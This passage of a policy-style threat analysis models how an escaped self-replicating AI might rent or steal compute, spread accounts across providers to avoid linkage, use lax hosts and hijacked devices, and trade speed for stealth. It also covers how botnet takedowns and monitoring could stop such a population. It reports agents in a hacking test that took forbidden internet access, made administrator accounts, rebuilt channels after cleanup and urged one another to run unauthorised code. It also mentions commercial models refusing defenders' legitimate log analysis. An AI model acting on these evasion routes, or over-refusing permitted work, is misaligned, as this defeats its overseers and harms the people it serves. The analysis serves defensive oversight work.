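The strongest models at any one time, by contrast, are getting larger. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion weights. A model of that size would take up 2,500 gigabytes even when compressed, and would need about 40 H100s to run with some room to spare. One per cent of the world's data-centre chips could hold about 10,000 copies, and renting the chips for each copy would cost about $2,800 a day. These models have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

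An AI might avoid part of this trade-off by mixing its hardware, as in the Toronto worm's design. Even a camera then becomes "a thinking node in the attack network", according to a description quoted in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*. A few thousand good machines could direct a far larger number of household devices. But the good machines would still limit how much thinking the network could do, and defenders who found them could disable many devices at once.

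How much protection scarce chips offer depends on which abilities an escaped AI needs. Breaking into a TV box that nobody has updated for years takes a fixed amount of skill, and a model small enough to run on the box will probably have that skill eventually. But to win customers from lawful AI services or avoid defenders who use the latest models, an escaped AI has to keep improving as they do. An AI that relies on those abilities would fall behind if it moved to small machines, so it has to stay on data-centre chips, which in most cases requires an account with the company that owns them.

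## Identity checks and account suspension at cloud providers

A company that rents out AI chips can stop an escaped AI when it signs up, when it asks for more chips, while it is running, or after someone complains. Each new account is as hard to open as the last, but the AI will find it harder to keep its accounts open as it adds more, mainly because accounts run by one AI tend to have something in common that links them.

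### From sign-up to suspension

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists what providers already collect about customers, including names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. But providers often approve small rentals without checking the customer's name, requiring only a working payment card and a way to receive a confirmation code.

The models tested in RepliBench failed the identity check every time, but it was stricter than an ordinary cloud sign-up, requiring a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. AISI described the check as a route into traditional finance. Signing up with a cloud company was a separate task, and the models were consistently good at obtaining compute. Failing the document check would therefore hurt an escaped AI mostly by denying it a bank account or card in a false name, and only sometimes by shutting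 it out of a cloud company directly.

There is little later evidence. AISI reported its third-quarter 2025 results by task group, without a separate score for the identity check. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models showing behaviours relevant to loss of control "typically fail in basic ways or are detected", but its chart on replication covered GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were by then at least about a year old. The failures in RepliBench were also crude. Models often tried to draw the card from simple shapes, and better image generators should help with that.

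Large cloud companies commonly let new accounts rent few or no AI chips, and raise the limit as the customer pays its bills. A single copy of an escaped AI only has to wait for a higher limit, but a growing population needs more and more accounts.

Suppose each account can rent eight H100s, enough to run four copies of the model with 122 billion weights. Assume also that accounts last 30 days on average, that one application in ten succeeds, and that any two accounts have a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing something an investigator could trace, such as a payment card or a recovery address. The last row is the population that a $1 million market could support.

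| Copies | Accounts open | Applications per day | Average links per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 33 | 0.1 |
| 7,000 | 1,750 | 583 | 1.75 |

The identity check slows growth but doesn't cap it, because the number of applications per copy stays the same as the population grows. The number of links per account, however, rises. With 100 accounts, an investigator who closes one and follows its links usually finds no others. But a standard result about random networks is that once accounts average more than one link each, most of them soon join a single connected group. With 1,750 accounts, about 71% belong to this group, so an investigator who finds one of them and follows every link reaches about 1,250 accounts, which hold 5,000 copies.

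This only works if one company can see all the accounts. If the AI spreads the 1,750 accounts evenly over ten providers that share no information, each provider sees 175 accounts, with an average of 0.17 links per account, and the AI loses only 1.2 accounts on average each time one is discovered. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers share information to catch customers who evade checks. In this example, full sharing would raise the loss per discovery to more than a thousand accounts in most cases.

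While a copy runs, the provider can see how heavily it uses the machines and how much data it sends, but much of what happens inside a customer's machines is hidden from the provider by design. Cryptocurrency mining, the classic use of hijacked cloud accounts, is easier to detect because it keeps processors busy around the clock. Mining also usually earns less than the machines cost to rent, so a provider that sees it has good reason to suspect that someone else is paying. But many honest customers run language models on rented AI chips, so success at catching miners would be little evidence of how well providers could spot an escaped AI.

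The remaining evidence comes from outsiders who complain about spam or attacks from a provider's IP addresses. If an AI's copies behave badly, running more of them produces more complaints, but a copy that writes software for willing customers may never cause one.

### Stolen accounts

An AI can skip the sign-up by using someone else's account. Criminals already do this on a large scale, mainly with stolen keys, the strings of characters that programs use in place of a login. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 live Google keys on the public internet. The owners had posted the keys for harmless purposes, but the keys now also gave access to Google's Gemini models.

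Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has dealt with cases in which thieves used exposed keys within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. The buyers of stolen keys are often "transfer stations", resellers that pool many keys and sell cheap access to AI models. Pillar Security traced one reseller that offered discounts of 40% to 60%. Many model companies set no default usage limit and bill later, so a key's owner may not discover the theft until the charges are very large.

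Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the same trade. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some whose total reached $1 million before the access ended. At $100,000 a day, reaching $1 million would take about ten days, which would correspond to a removal rate of roughly 10% a day. This estimate is very rough, because spending probably varied and these were the worst cases.

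Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a smaller victim that noticed sooner, a team whose bill jumped from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours. The developers discovered the surge themselves and deleted the exposed keys. Google said its rules make customers responsible for protecting their own keys. One of the developers argued that providers should have stronger protection against such extreme jumps. That seems right, since a simple check could detect an increase this large.

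An unusually large bill can reveal that an account has been stolen, and the bill grows with the number of AI copies running on the account. Running a leading model in the Bottleneck Labs test cost about $133 a day, so the $41,000 a day that this team lost would have paid for about 300 such agents. A single agent would add about $4,000 to the monthly bill, which would stand out on an account that normally spends $180 but would be only 0.4% of a $1 million bill. An AI that ran only one copy on each large account might last for months, but it would need a separate large account for every copy.

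An account doesn't have to last long to be useful. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes attackers who set up AI agents after breaking into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems and changed their internet addresses without an operator. If an escaped AI could do the same, a provider that took two days to close a hijacked account would often be too late to stop the AI from finding replacement accounts.

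#### What the figures miss

All these cases come from thefts that somebody noticed. Providers' statistics can't include unnoticed abuse, which may make up most of the abuse going on at any moment. Suppose investigators find 80% of stolen accounts after an average of five days, and thieves use the other 20% unnoticed for a year. The published average would be five days, but the true average would be 77. About 95% of the stolen accounts in use on a typical day would be from the unnoticed 20%.

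A provider could better estimate the true figure by closely examining a random sample of accounts, including ones that had raised no alarm. Without such a check, fast suspensions of known abusers are weak evidence that d is high.

The record of theft also provides little evidence about an AI that pays for its own computing. Most of the known cases came to light because someone received a bill for computing they hadn't used. If an AI rents chips under a false name and pays on time, no one is wrongly billed, and the provider makes money.

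### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies promise customers not to act on complaints. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes these "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and rely on permissive policies, friendly jurisdictions and layers of resellers. An escaped AI might be an attractive customer because it could pay in cryptocurrency and would have reason to avoid the police.

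Virtualine, a Russian-speaking "bulletproof" host, boasted on a criminal forum in June 2025 that it ignored abuse complaints. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that authorities in three countries complained to it in January about one of its customers. The FBI seized its main web domain in October. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm cited in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026), found that Virtualine had received almost one-fifth of this year's known illicit payments to such hosts. TRM also warned that losing a domain makes a service harder to find but doesn't prove that its operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers.

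Governments have put more direct pressure on other hosts. The United States sanctioned the Aeza Group in July 2025 and joined Britain and Australia in sanctioning Media Land that November. Media Land's operator kept a separate criminal hosting service running until late April 2026, when the service failed for several days and customers began to leave. Intel 471 found a Russian court record from the same week that showed the operator under house arrest in a fraud case, so the arrest, rather than the sanctions, may have brought the service down. In July, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that led to more than $62 million in losses.

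Intel 471 concludes that all this has split the market among newer and smaller hosts without reducing demand. For an escaped AI, a nine-month wait between complaint and seizure would amount to a very low removal rate, about 0.4% a day. But it would probably lose many copies at once if police seized the servers as well as the domain.

Bulletproof hosts mostly rent out ordinary servers for things like phishing pages, spam and the control of malicious software. These uses don't require data-centre AI chips, and Intel 471 gives no sign that the hosts have many. Bulletproof hosting would therefore be more useful for an agent's software and notes than for running a large model. Criminals also increasingly rent disposable virtual servers from lawful cloud companies, where they can blend in but the company can still cut them off.

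### Rules on who may rent

No general American rule yet requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but the Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. Under the proposal, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of certain AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Running a copy of an existing model is not training, so the reporting duty would probably not apply to an escaped AI, but the identity check could.

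The comment period on the proposed rule closed in April 2024. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* says the final rule was still unpublished in 2026 and that companies would have a year to comply after publication. VOVE ID has a commercial interest in the subject, but a database of AI laws also lists the rule as proposed.

A different US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires an export licence for advanced chips that will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Until then, US export controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting out remote access to chips to customers who couldn't lawfully receive the chips themselves (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

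Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 chips, enough to run 380 copies of an AI on two chips each. An AI that posed as a small company in Ohio or Portugal wouldn't fall under the rule. The rule may still help a little, because data centres that must find out who ultimately owns their large customers will get better at checking customers in general.

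Most proposals for identity checks share this focus on size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies verify users above a set amount of compute, because it is about the training of powerful models. Training takes thousands of chips in one place, whereas an escaped AI can run on chips rented two at a time under many names. To catch it, a rule would have to cover rentals of a few chips, or require providers to add up the rentals of accounts that appear to belong together. The 2023 proposal for sharing information between providers also listed warning signs that would work for small customers, such as an unclear source of funds or a use that doesn't match the stated purpose. Checking every small customer for these signs would cost money and annoy many honest customers.

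### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent that uses a company's model service doesn't need its own AI chips, and it can copy itself easily. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay, discusses agents built on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model tools and a long-term memory. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one such agent from another. The agent can upload these files to a new server in about a second and start OpenClaw there. The copy has the same character and goals and uses the same model service.

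A file of weights can easily be a million times larger. In the Palisade test, Claude Opus 4 mostly failed at the step of moving this file, which these agents skip.

The agent depends on outsiders for every decision. The essay lists four ways to shut it down: the host can close its server, the model company can refuse its requests, financial companies can cut off its funds, and defenders can exploit security flaws in its software. The model company is probably in the best position to act, because agents of this kind commonly send much of their defining text with each request. Fifty kilobytes of text is about 12,000 tokens. Once the company has a sample from one copy, it can search all its traffic for the same passages. Copying makes the agent easier to find, because each new copy sends the same text from another account.

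The agents could rewrite their files to avoid being blocked, and some would diverge anyway as they added notes. According to the essay, the surviving versions would tend to be the ones best at spreading. A company that blocked only the obvious versions would leave the others with less competition.

An agent that is cut off can also switch suppliers. According to the March essay, only the most sophisticated models could run as long-lived agents at the time, which gave a handful of companies a great deal of control. The essay predicted that this control would weaken as more models, including open-weight ones, became good enough. Tests by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues suggest that this is happening, since open-weight models in both carried out long attacks and started new copies.

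An agent that switches to an open-weight model might still buy answers from a company that hosts it, and that company can refuse the agent too. But many companies can host the same model, so the agent needs only one that doesn't check its customers closely. To escape this control completely, the agent would have to run the model itself on rented or hijacked chips, and it would lose the advantage of being small.

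#### Running on other people's models

Criminals also avoid model companies' bans by hijacking models that other people run. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that looks for AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan its attacks, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The models' owners pay for the computing. People run this agent and profit from it, but an escaped AI could use exposed models in the same way.

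The security company Symantec learned about the agent from a decoy that imitated an open model. The agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. Over the monitoring period, the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models and keys to use.

Decoys are one of the few defences that clearly work better against large numbers of agents. If 1% of the open models are decoys, an agent that tries ten models has about a 10% chance of encountering one. A thousand such agents would have about 100 encounters in total, and because they carry much the same instructions, any one encounter could help defenders recognise the other agents.

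### Better forgeries and better detection

Getting better at forging documents helps an escaped AI a lot at first, but further improvement helps much less. If its success rate at identity checks rises from 1% to 50%, the number of applications it needs per account falls from 100 to two on average. Perfect forgery would only reduce that to one. Identity checks therefore work well against an AI that can't pass them, but they add little protection once it usually can, unless providers make them harder, for example by asking customers to appear in person.

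Detection of unusual behaviour should hold up better, because providers can use AI too and can compare millions of customers. Its weakness is false alarms. If an escaped AI runs 1,000 of a provider's million accounts, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers produces about 10,900 alarms, of which only 8% are correct. The provider can't suspend all those customers, so it has to investigate them or ignore most of the alarms. If the AI runs 10,000 accounts, nearly half the alarms are correct, and the provider has much better grounds for acting quickly. Detection therefore acts as negative feedback on the AI's growth, but it is much less effective while the population is small.

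Honest customers' activity is also starting to look more like an escaped AI's. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts watch for servers that contact model companies frequently, but says that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very hard. A lawful business that lets an agent open accounts, rent chips and pay bills will produce much the same pattern of activity.

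#### One lax provider

An AI can apply to many cloud providers and use the one with the weakest identity checks. Suppose 19 out of 20 providers reject 99% of false applications and the other rejects only half. An AI that applies once to each would get 0.69 accounts on average, nearly three-quarters of them from the lax provider. Raising the lax provider's rejection rate to 99% would cut that average by 71%, while raising the other 19 providers' rates to 99.9% would cut it by only a quarter.

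A cloud provider with lax identity checks raises the limit on an escaped AI's growth only by about the number of copies it has room for. If each copy needs two H100s, a provider with 5,000 of them can hold at most 2,500 copies, and other customers will want some of the chips. Those copies would also all depend on one company, so a change of management, a court order or a cut-off by the company's own suppliers could remove them all.

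A very capable AI might prefer to become a good customer of a strict provider. It could set up a company, win real clients, pay its bills for a year and then ask to rent 800 chips on one account. Those chips would run 400 copies, so a population of 7,000 would need only 18 accounts, too few for investigators to find many links between them. But sales staff and credit checkers would look at such a customer more closely than at one renting two chips, and the AI would lose 400 copies with each account they closed.

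## Detection and takedown

An AI that runs on hijacked machines has no account for a provider to close, so someone has to notice the machines, work out what connects them and disable them, usually in several countries at once. Police and security firms have done this to many botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines that follow common instructions. Botnets are the closest precedent for an escaped AI, though the AI would be harder to disable in some ways and easier to spot in others.

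### The steps of a takedown

Detecting a botnet starts when a company reports an attack or a decoy machine records an attempted break-in, and a security firm obtains the malicious program. Analysts take the program apart to learn how it receives orders. In most botnets, each machine contacts a command server that the criminals control, but in a peer-to-peer botnet the machines pass orders to one another. Once analysts understand the messages, they can watch the traffic, list any command servers and estimate how many machines belong to the network.

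Investigators then usually need a judge's permission, because they will seize other people's servers and may send commands to other people's computers. KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Hacks QakBot, Quietly Removes Botnet Infections* (2023) lists three American warrant applications for the operation against Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into companies. The applications covered the botnet's servers in the United States, the operators' cryptocurrency, and a file that would remove Qakbot from victims' computers.

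In August 2023 the FBI gained access to the Qakbot botnet's control system and routed its traffic through FBI servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, those servers told infected computers to download a file that would remove Qakbot. This worked because an infected computer follows commands from whoever controls its command channel. But Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines and helped notify their owners, warned in *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023) that the computers could still contain other malware and might still belong to other botnets.

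Defenders can also disable a peer-to-peer network by spreading a false list of peers through it. They did this in 2014 to GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins. The list passed from machine to machine until the machines were communicating only with the defenders, a technique known as sinkholing. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, defenders had to disrupt the operator's other systems at the same time, or he might have regained control in the first few hours. The operation isolated more than 2 million machines.

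In May 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners cut all four of the Glassworm botnet's control channels at once, according to the company's *Disrupting Glassworm*. If one channel had kept working, the operators could probably have used it to send the infected machines to new servers.

Arrests often come months or years after the technical work, if they come at all.

### What became of five botnets

| Botnet and date of action | Size | What defenders did | What followed |
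|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Over 50,000 machines | Disabled the first version | A second version with 120,000 machines within three weeks |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Over 700,000 infections in four years | Took over servers, removed the program remotely | Back after three months |
| Kimwolf, Aisuru and two others, March 2026 | Over 3 million devices | Seized servers and web domains | Kimwolf still running months later |
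| Sality, August 2026 | Over 15,000 machines | Sent false peer lists, seized domains | Operator still at large |
| XCPE, November 2026 | Over 1.3 million devices | Acted against the network and the device maker | Too recent to judge |

Police and security firms rarely publish the share of a botnet's machines they removed, and the totals they do publish can mislead. The total for the Qakbot botnet, about 700,000 machines, covers infections between July 2019 and August 2023, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). That is about 14,000 a month. If an infection typically lasted three months, only about 42,000 machines would have been in the botnet at any one time.

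The Kelihos figures, from a news story reproduced by the security database Vulners, are more useful for testing the repeated-takedown rule. Suppose the second version grew from the machines that the first takedown missed. If that takedown removed 99% of the 50,000 machines, the remaining 500 grew 240-fold to 120,000 in three weeks, doubling every 2.7 days. To keep the botnet from exceeding 50,000 again, defenders would have had to remove nearly 99.6% of it every three weeks. Whatever share the first takedown actually removed, defenders needed to leave less than half as many infected machines as it did.

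Even that may be too optimistic, because the gang might not have needed any survivors. It had already run two other botnets, Storm and Waledac, and could have started again by infecting new machines. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies Pyotr Levashov as the main figure behind all three. Kelihos was still operating worldwide when police arrested him in 2017. The arrest and a final sinkholing operation ended it.

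Qakbot's operators stayed free. The U.S. prosecutor announced that the seizures would keep the botnet from "resurrecting", but Jessica Lyons of The Register reports that it was back three months later. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing (2025), the group also kept breaking into companies without the botnet. The department charged the group's alleged leader in 2025 and accused him of directing attacks as late as January of that year.

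Kimwolf's developers responded even faster. The botnet grew out of an older one, Aisuru, in October 2025 and spread mainly through cheap Android TV boxes. The network company Lumen began cutting off both botnets' command servers that month. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it had cut off more than 550 by January, about six a day, but by then Kimwolf had infected over 2 million devices. On 3 February, Palo Alto Networks found a new version with backup control channels, which the developers had added in response to takedowns in December, at most two months earlier.

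The Kimwolf botnet already had code designed to survive a seizure when police acted against it in March. DW's *Germany* (2026) describes a joint operation by Germany, the United States and Canada. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man accused of building and running the botnet, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Kimwolf was still running months later, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

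Fixing the weakness that lets intruders in may help more than removing their servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet's spread slowed somewhat after the security firm Synthient published the weakness it was using. But other botnets copied the technique and targeted the same devices. Takedowns can also help rival botnets grow. A researcher at Lumen told CyberScoop that the seizure of an earlier botnet, Rapper Bot, and the arrest of its alleged leader had allowed Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength. If defenders remove an intruder from a device but don't fix the weakness, another intruder can take over the device, and that intruder could be an escaped AI.

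The Sality botnet survived from 2003 until its takedown. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes how CrowdStrike fed false information into the lists that the infected machines used to find each other. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* counts over 15,000 infected machines, but The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) cites a peak of up to one million. If that peak is right, about 98% of the botnet had disappeared before the takedown, most likely because owners had replaced or cleaned their computers faster than Sality infected new ones.

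The people behind the XCPE botnet were unusually easy to find. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reports that a coalition of security firms working with Japan's police concluded that the Chinese company Videostrong had deliberately built the botnet into its own devices. A manufacturer with products to sell has much more to lose than an anonymous operator, and Google banned Videostrong, according to *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026).

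A botnet with a central point of control is easier to disable, but to keep it down, defenders have to deal with the people who can rebuild it or the machines it can return to, preferably both. Arrests have a mixed record. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious networks, expected the arrest of one alleged developer in 2025 to bring a lasting decline, but another network that police had targeted came back.

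Botnets overall look more like a population near its upper limit than one that is dying out. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026* counted 14,952 command servers, down 30% from the previous six months. The drop returned the total to about its early 2024 level, after two periods of strong growth.

### An AI that can rebuild itself

In these cases, police found the operator the hardest part of the botnet to remove. He kept the software and the skill outside the network and used them to start again. An escaped AI doesn't need an operator, because every copy could have everything required to rebuild the population. If a takedown removes 99% of 1,000 copies, ten remain. At the growth and loss rates used earlier, the chance that all ten copies and their descendants die out by luck is about 4%.

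An AI also can't be sent to prison, and security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, doubts that the prospect of arrest would deter AI agents: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." That is slightly overstated, since an AI that is trying to keep running can still lose copies. But a criminal might give up a profitable botnet to avoid ten years in prison, and police can't threaten an AI with anything comparable. They could still deter people who knowingly help one, for example by renting it servers. Rohlf also thought autonomous replication was very unlikely in the short to medium term. The tests of 2026 have made that forecast much harder to defend, but his point about deterrence doesn't depend on it.

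Isolating machines from each other would also achieve less against an escaped AI than against an ordinary botnet. When CrowdStrike did this to the Sality botnet, the machines stayed infected but could no longer receive orders or new software. A copy of an AI that has its own weights could keep working and making further copies without contact with the others. Sinkholing would mainly disable agents that depend on a model running elsewhere, as most of the machines in the Toronto worm's design do.

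Remote cleaning relies on machines following commands. An escaped AI might not follow them, but it might be possible to trick. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a review of the July break-in, reports that the company's agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on outside systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Defenders who got into a channel shared by an escaped AI's copies might be able to mislead them in the same way, at least until the copies learned to check who was writing.

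#### The trace of a large file

An AI's size makes it easier to detect. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thinks defenders would almost certainly catch an AI that sent 100 gigabytes through a company network each time it broke into a machine. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore contrasts this with a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, that we are "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

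Defenders isolated 2 million computers in the GameOver Zeus case, so spreading to thousands of computers wouldn't by itself protect an escaped AI. Ladish's warning is stronger if each computer can rebuild the rest. O'Reilly's argument depends on the size of the model and the kind of network. An ordinary 100-megabit connection can transfer a 27-billion-weight model, compressed to 13.5 gigabytes, in 18 minutes. That is about as much data as a household uses to stream four or five hours of high-definition video. Large model files are routine traffic in a data centre. The transfer would stand out most on a monitored office network, but many companies don't monitor theirs well.

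Running the model also leaves traces, which are most obvious on expensive graphics processors. A TV box may stutter or crash if a model takes up most of its memory, but its owner is more likely to unplug it than to report it, so the AI would lose the machine without defenders finding out.

### How long it took to stop OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gives some idea of how quickly people notice and stop AI agents. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability and broke in to look for material that would help them pass. Their models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, so this was a breakout and not a full escape. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August technical report.

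| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a shared message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders take a damaged internal service offline and cancel the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet with a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
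| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives the alert that leads to the discovery and starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test from running at all |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down and its weights locked away |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in June. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI therefore had information that could have prompted an earlier stop, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know what the message board meant.

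The agents weren't multiplying like an escaped AI, but a population that doubled every five days would have grown fivefold in the 12 days between 8 and 20 July. By 20 July, it would have grown 24-fold since the alert on 27 June and about 2,000-fold since late May. In the two days that Hugging Face needed to cut the agents off after they entered its main systems, the population would have grown by only about a third.

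Hugging Face, an outsider, was therefore much quicker than the developer, even though the attack on its main systems began on a Saturday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI that sorted through its security alerts. The agents also left plenty to find. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites 17,613 recorded actions, starting on 9 July. Agents that needed to stay hidden to survive would probably have acted less conspicuously.

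Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. After it cut the agents off, they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and kept going for another six days. In *The Law of Stop*, legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes this as a general problem with AI agents: "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". The problem would be larger with an escaped AI, because each victim would see only the copies on its own machines.

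OpenAI could go further because it owned the machines and held the weights. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 places where the agents had been leaving messages. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later encrypted the main model and withdrew researchers' access to it. Even with these powers, OpenAI needed nine days to find and shut down the last version. Defenders would have none of these powers against an AI running on machines with thousands of different owners.

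The events of early July also show agents recovering from something like a takedown. When responders rebuilt the damaged service, they wiped the message board without realising how important it was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different way to make a message board. On 19 July, agents running on another model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The missed copy in the Toronto experiment had recovered in much the same way, using passwords that still worked.

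OpenAI has since set itself tighter deadlines. According to CyberScoop, staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and the work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. A half-hour delay would hardly matter at any plausible doubling time for a large model, but the rule covers only agents on machines OpenAI can pause.

### When sightings slow growth

More copies lead to more sightings, but this alone doesn't make detection a negative feedback. Suppose each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of being noticed and reported. Ten times as many copies would produce ten times as many reports, but the risk to each copy would be the same. If each report led only to the removal of that copy, the removal rate would stay at 0.01% a day at any population size.

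The feedback comes from what defenders learn. One captured copy can reveal file names, habits or addresses that help to find others. Let q be the daily chance that a copy gives itself away, and f the share of the whole population that defenders remove as a result of one sighting. A population of N copies produces qN sightings a day, and each costs it fN copies, so the daily losses are qfN². This is the same form as the rising losses in the ceiling equation, with

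k = qf

If q is one in 10,000 and f is 10%, then k is 0.00001, the value used earlier, and a population that would otherwise double every five days stops growing at about 13,900 copies. If a sighting exposes only 1% of the population, the limit is ten times higher.

More sightings also give police and companies more reason to act. In the OpenAI case, the agents' heavy traffic crashed an internal service, which led to the first serious response. Kimwolf took part in record-breaking attacks, and police seized its servers five months after it appeared. Sality lasted 23 years, and in the last eight it mostly stole small amounts of cryptocurrency. Its size doesn't explain why it lasted, since it was once much larger, so conspicuous behaviour may matter more than size.

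The feedback also arrives late. If q is one in 10,000 and the population starts from one copy and doubles every five days, the first report is expected after 52 days, when there are about 1,400 copies. If investigators need 20 reports to recognise that a single AI is behind them, they will have enough about three weeks later, when there are about 28,000 copies. If they then spend 30 days getting warrants and coordinating with other countries, the population grows another 64-fold, to about 1.8 million, unless something else slows it. Cutting this preparation time would help much more than getting the first report a few days sooner.

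### Stealth and speed

An AI that copies itself quickly makes more attempts and has less time to be careful with each. Suppose that doubling the speed therefore quadruples the daily risk from copying, while the risk from running stays at one in 10,000. The table is based on a copying risk of about eight in 10,000 for an AI that doubles every five days, and on the loss of 10% of the AI's copies at each sighting.

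| Doubling time | Daily chance that a copy gives itself away | Ceiling | Time to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 8.7 in 10,000 | 1,600 copies | 53 days |
| 14 days | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2,500 copies | 158 days |
| 35 days | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1,700 copies | 376 days |

Growing more slowly helps an escaped AI only up to a point. The AI that doubles every 14 days ends up with more than 1.5 times as many copies as the fastest one, but takes three times as long. At slower rates, the risk from just running exceeds the risk from copying, so making fewer copies adds little safety. The exact numbers aren't meaningful, but the pattern holds whenever hurrying raises the risk faster than it raises the growth rate.

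An AI on hijacked machines has to grow fast enough to replace the machines it loses in the ordinary way. If it loses 3% of them a day, an AI that would otherwise double every 35 days adds only 2% a day and dies out even if no one is looking for it. An AI that rents its machines and pays on time can survive with slower growth.

Human attackers have already moved towards stealth, which Rohlf lists as one reason internet-wide worms became rare after the 2000s, along with faster repairs, more varied software and organised sinkholing. Attackers could also get more from a secret security flaw by using it to spy than by releasing a worm that would reveal it. An escaped AI with long-term aims might prefer stealth for similar reasons, but one that was trying to finish a task, like OpenAI's agents, might act without regard to what happened afterwards.

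### The hider and the searcher

A more capable AI can lower q by behaving more like ordinary software, and lower f by making its copies differ. More capable defenders can raise both. The AI has a slight advantage because f can't exceed 100%, while q has no fixed minimum. Raising f from 10% to 100% offsets a tenfold fall in q, but defenders can't offset another tenfold fall by raising f further, so they have to find new ways to detect the copies.

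In practice, q can fall only so far, because a copy has to use memory and processing power, communicate with other machines, and either earn money or break into something. A copy that did none of this would be nearly invisible, but it also wouldn't grow. A manufacturer that can inspect every device it sells, or an owner who checks the machine from outside the operating system, could find a 13-gigabyte file however cleverly the AI behaved, though few people check their TV boxes.

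AI already speeds up the search. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which it says would usually take days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried had safeguards that couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so they refused to process real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. An escaped AI that runs its own weights would face no such refusals from a provider, so defenders who rely on the best commercial models need to arrange access before an attack.

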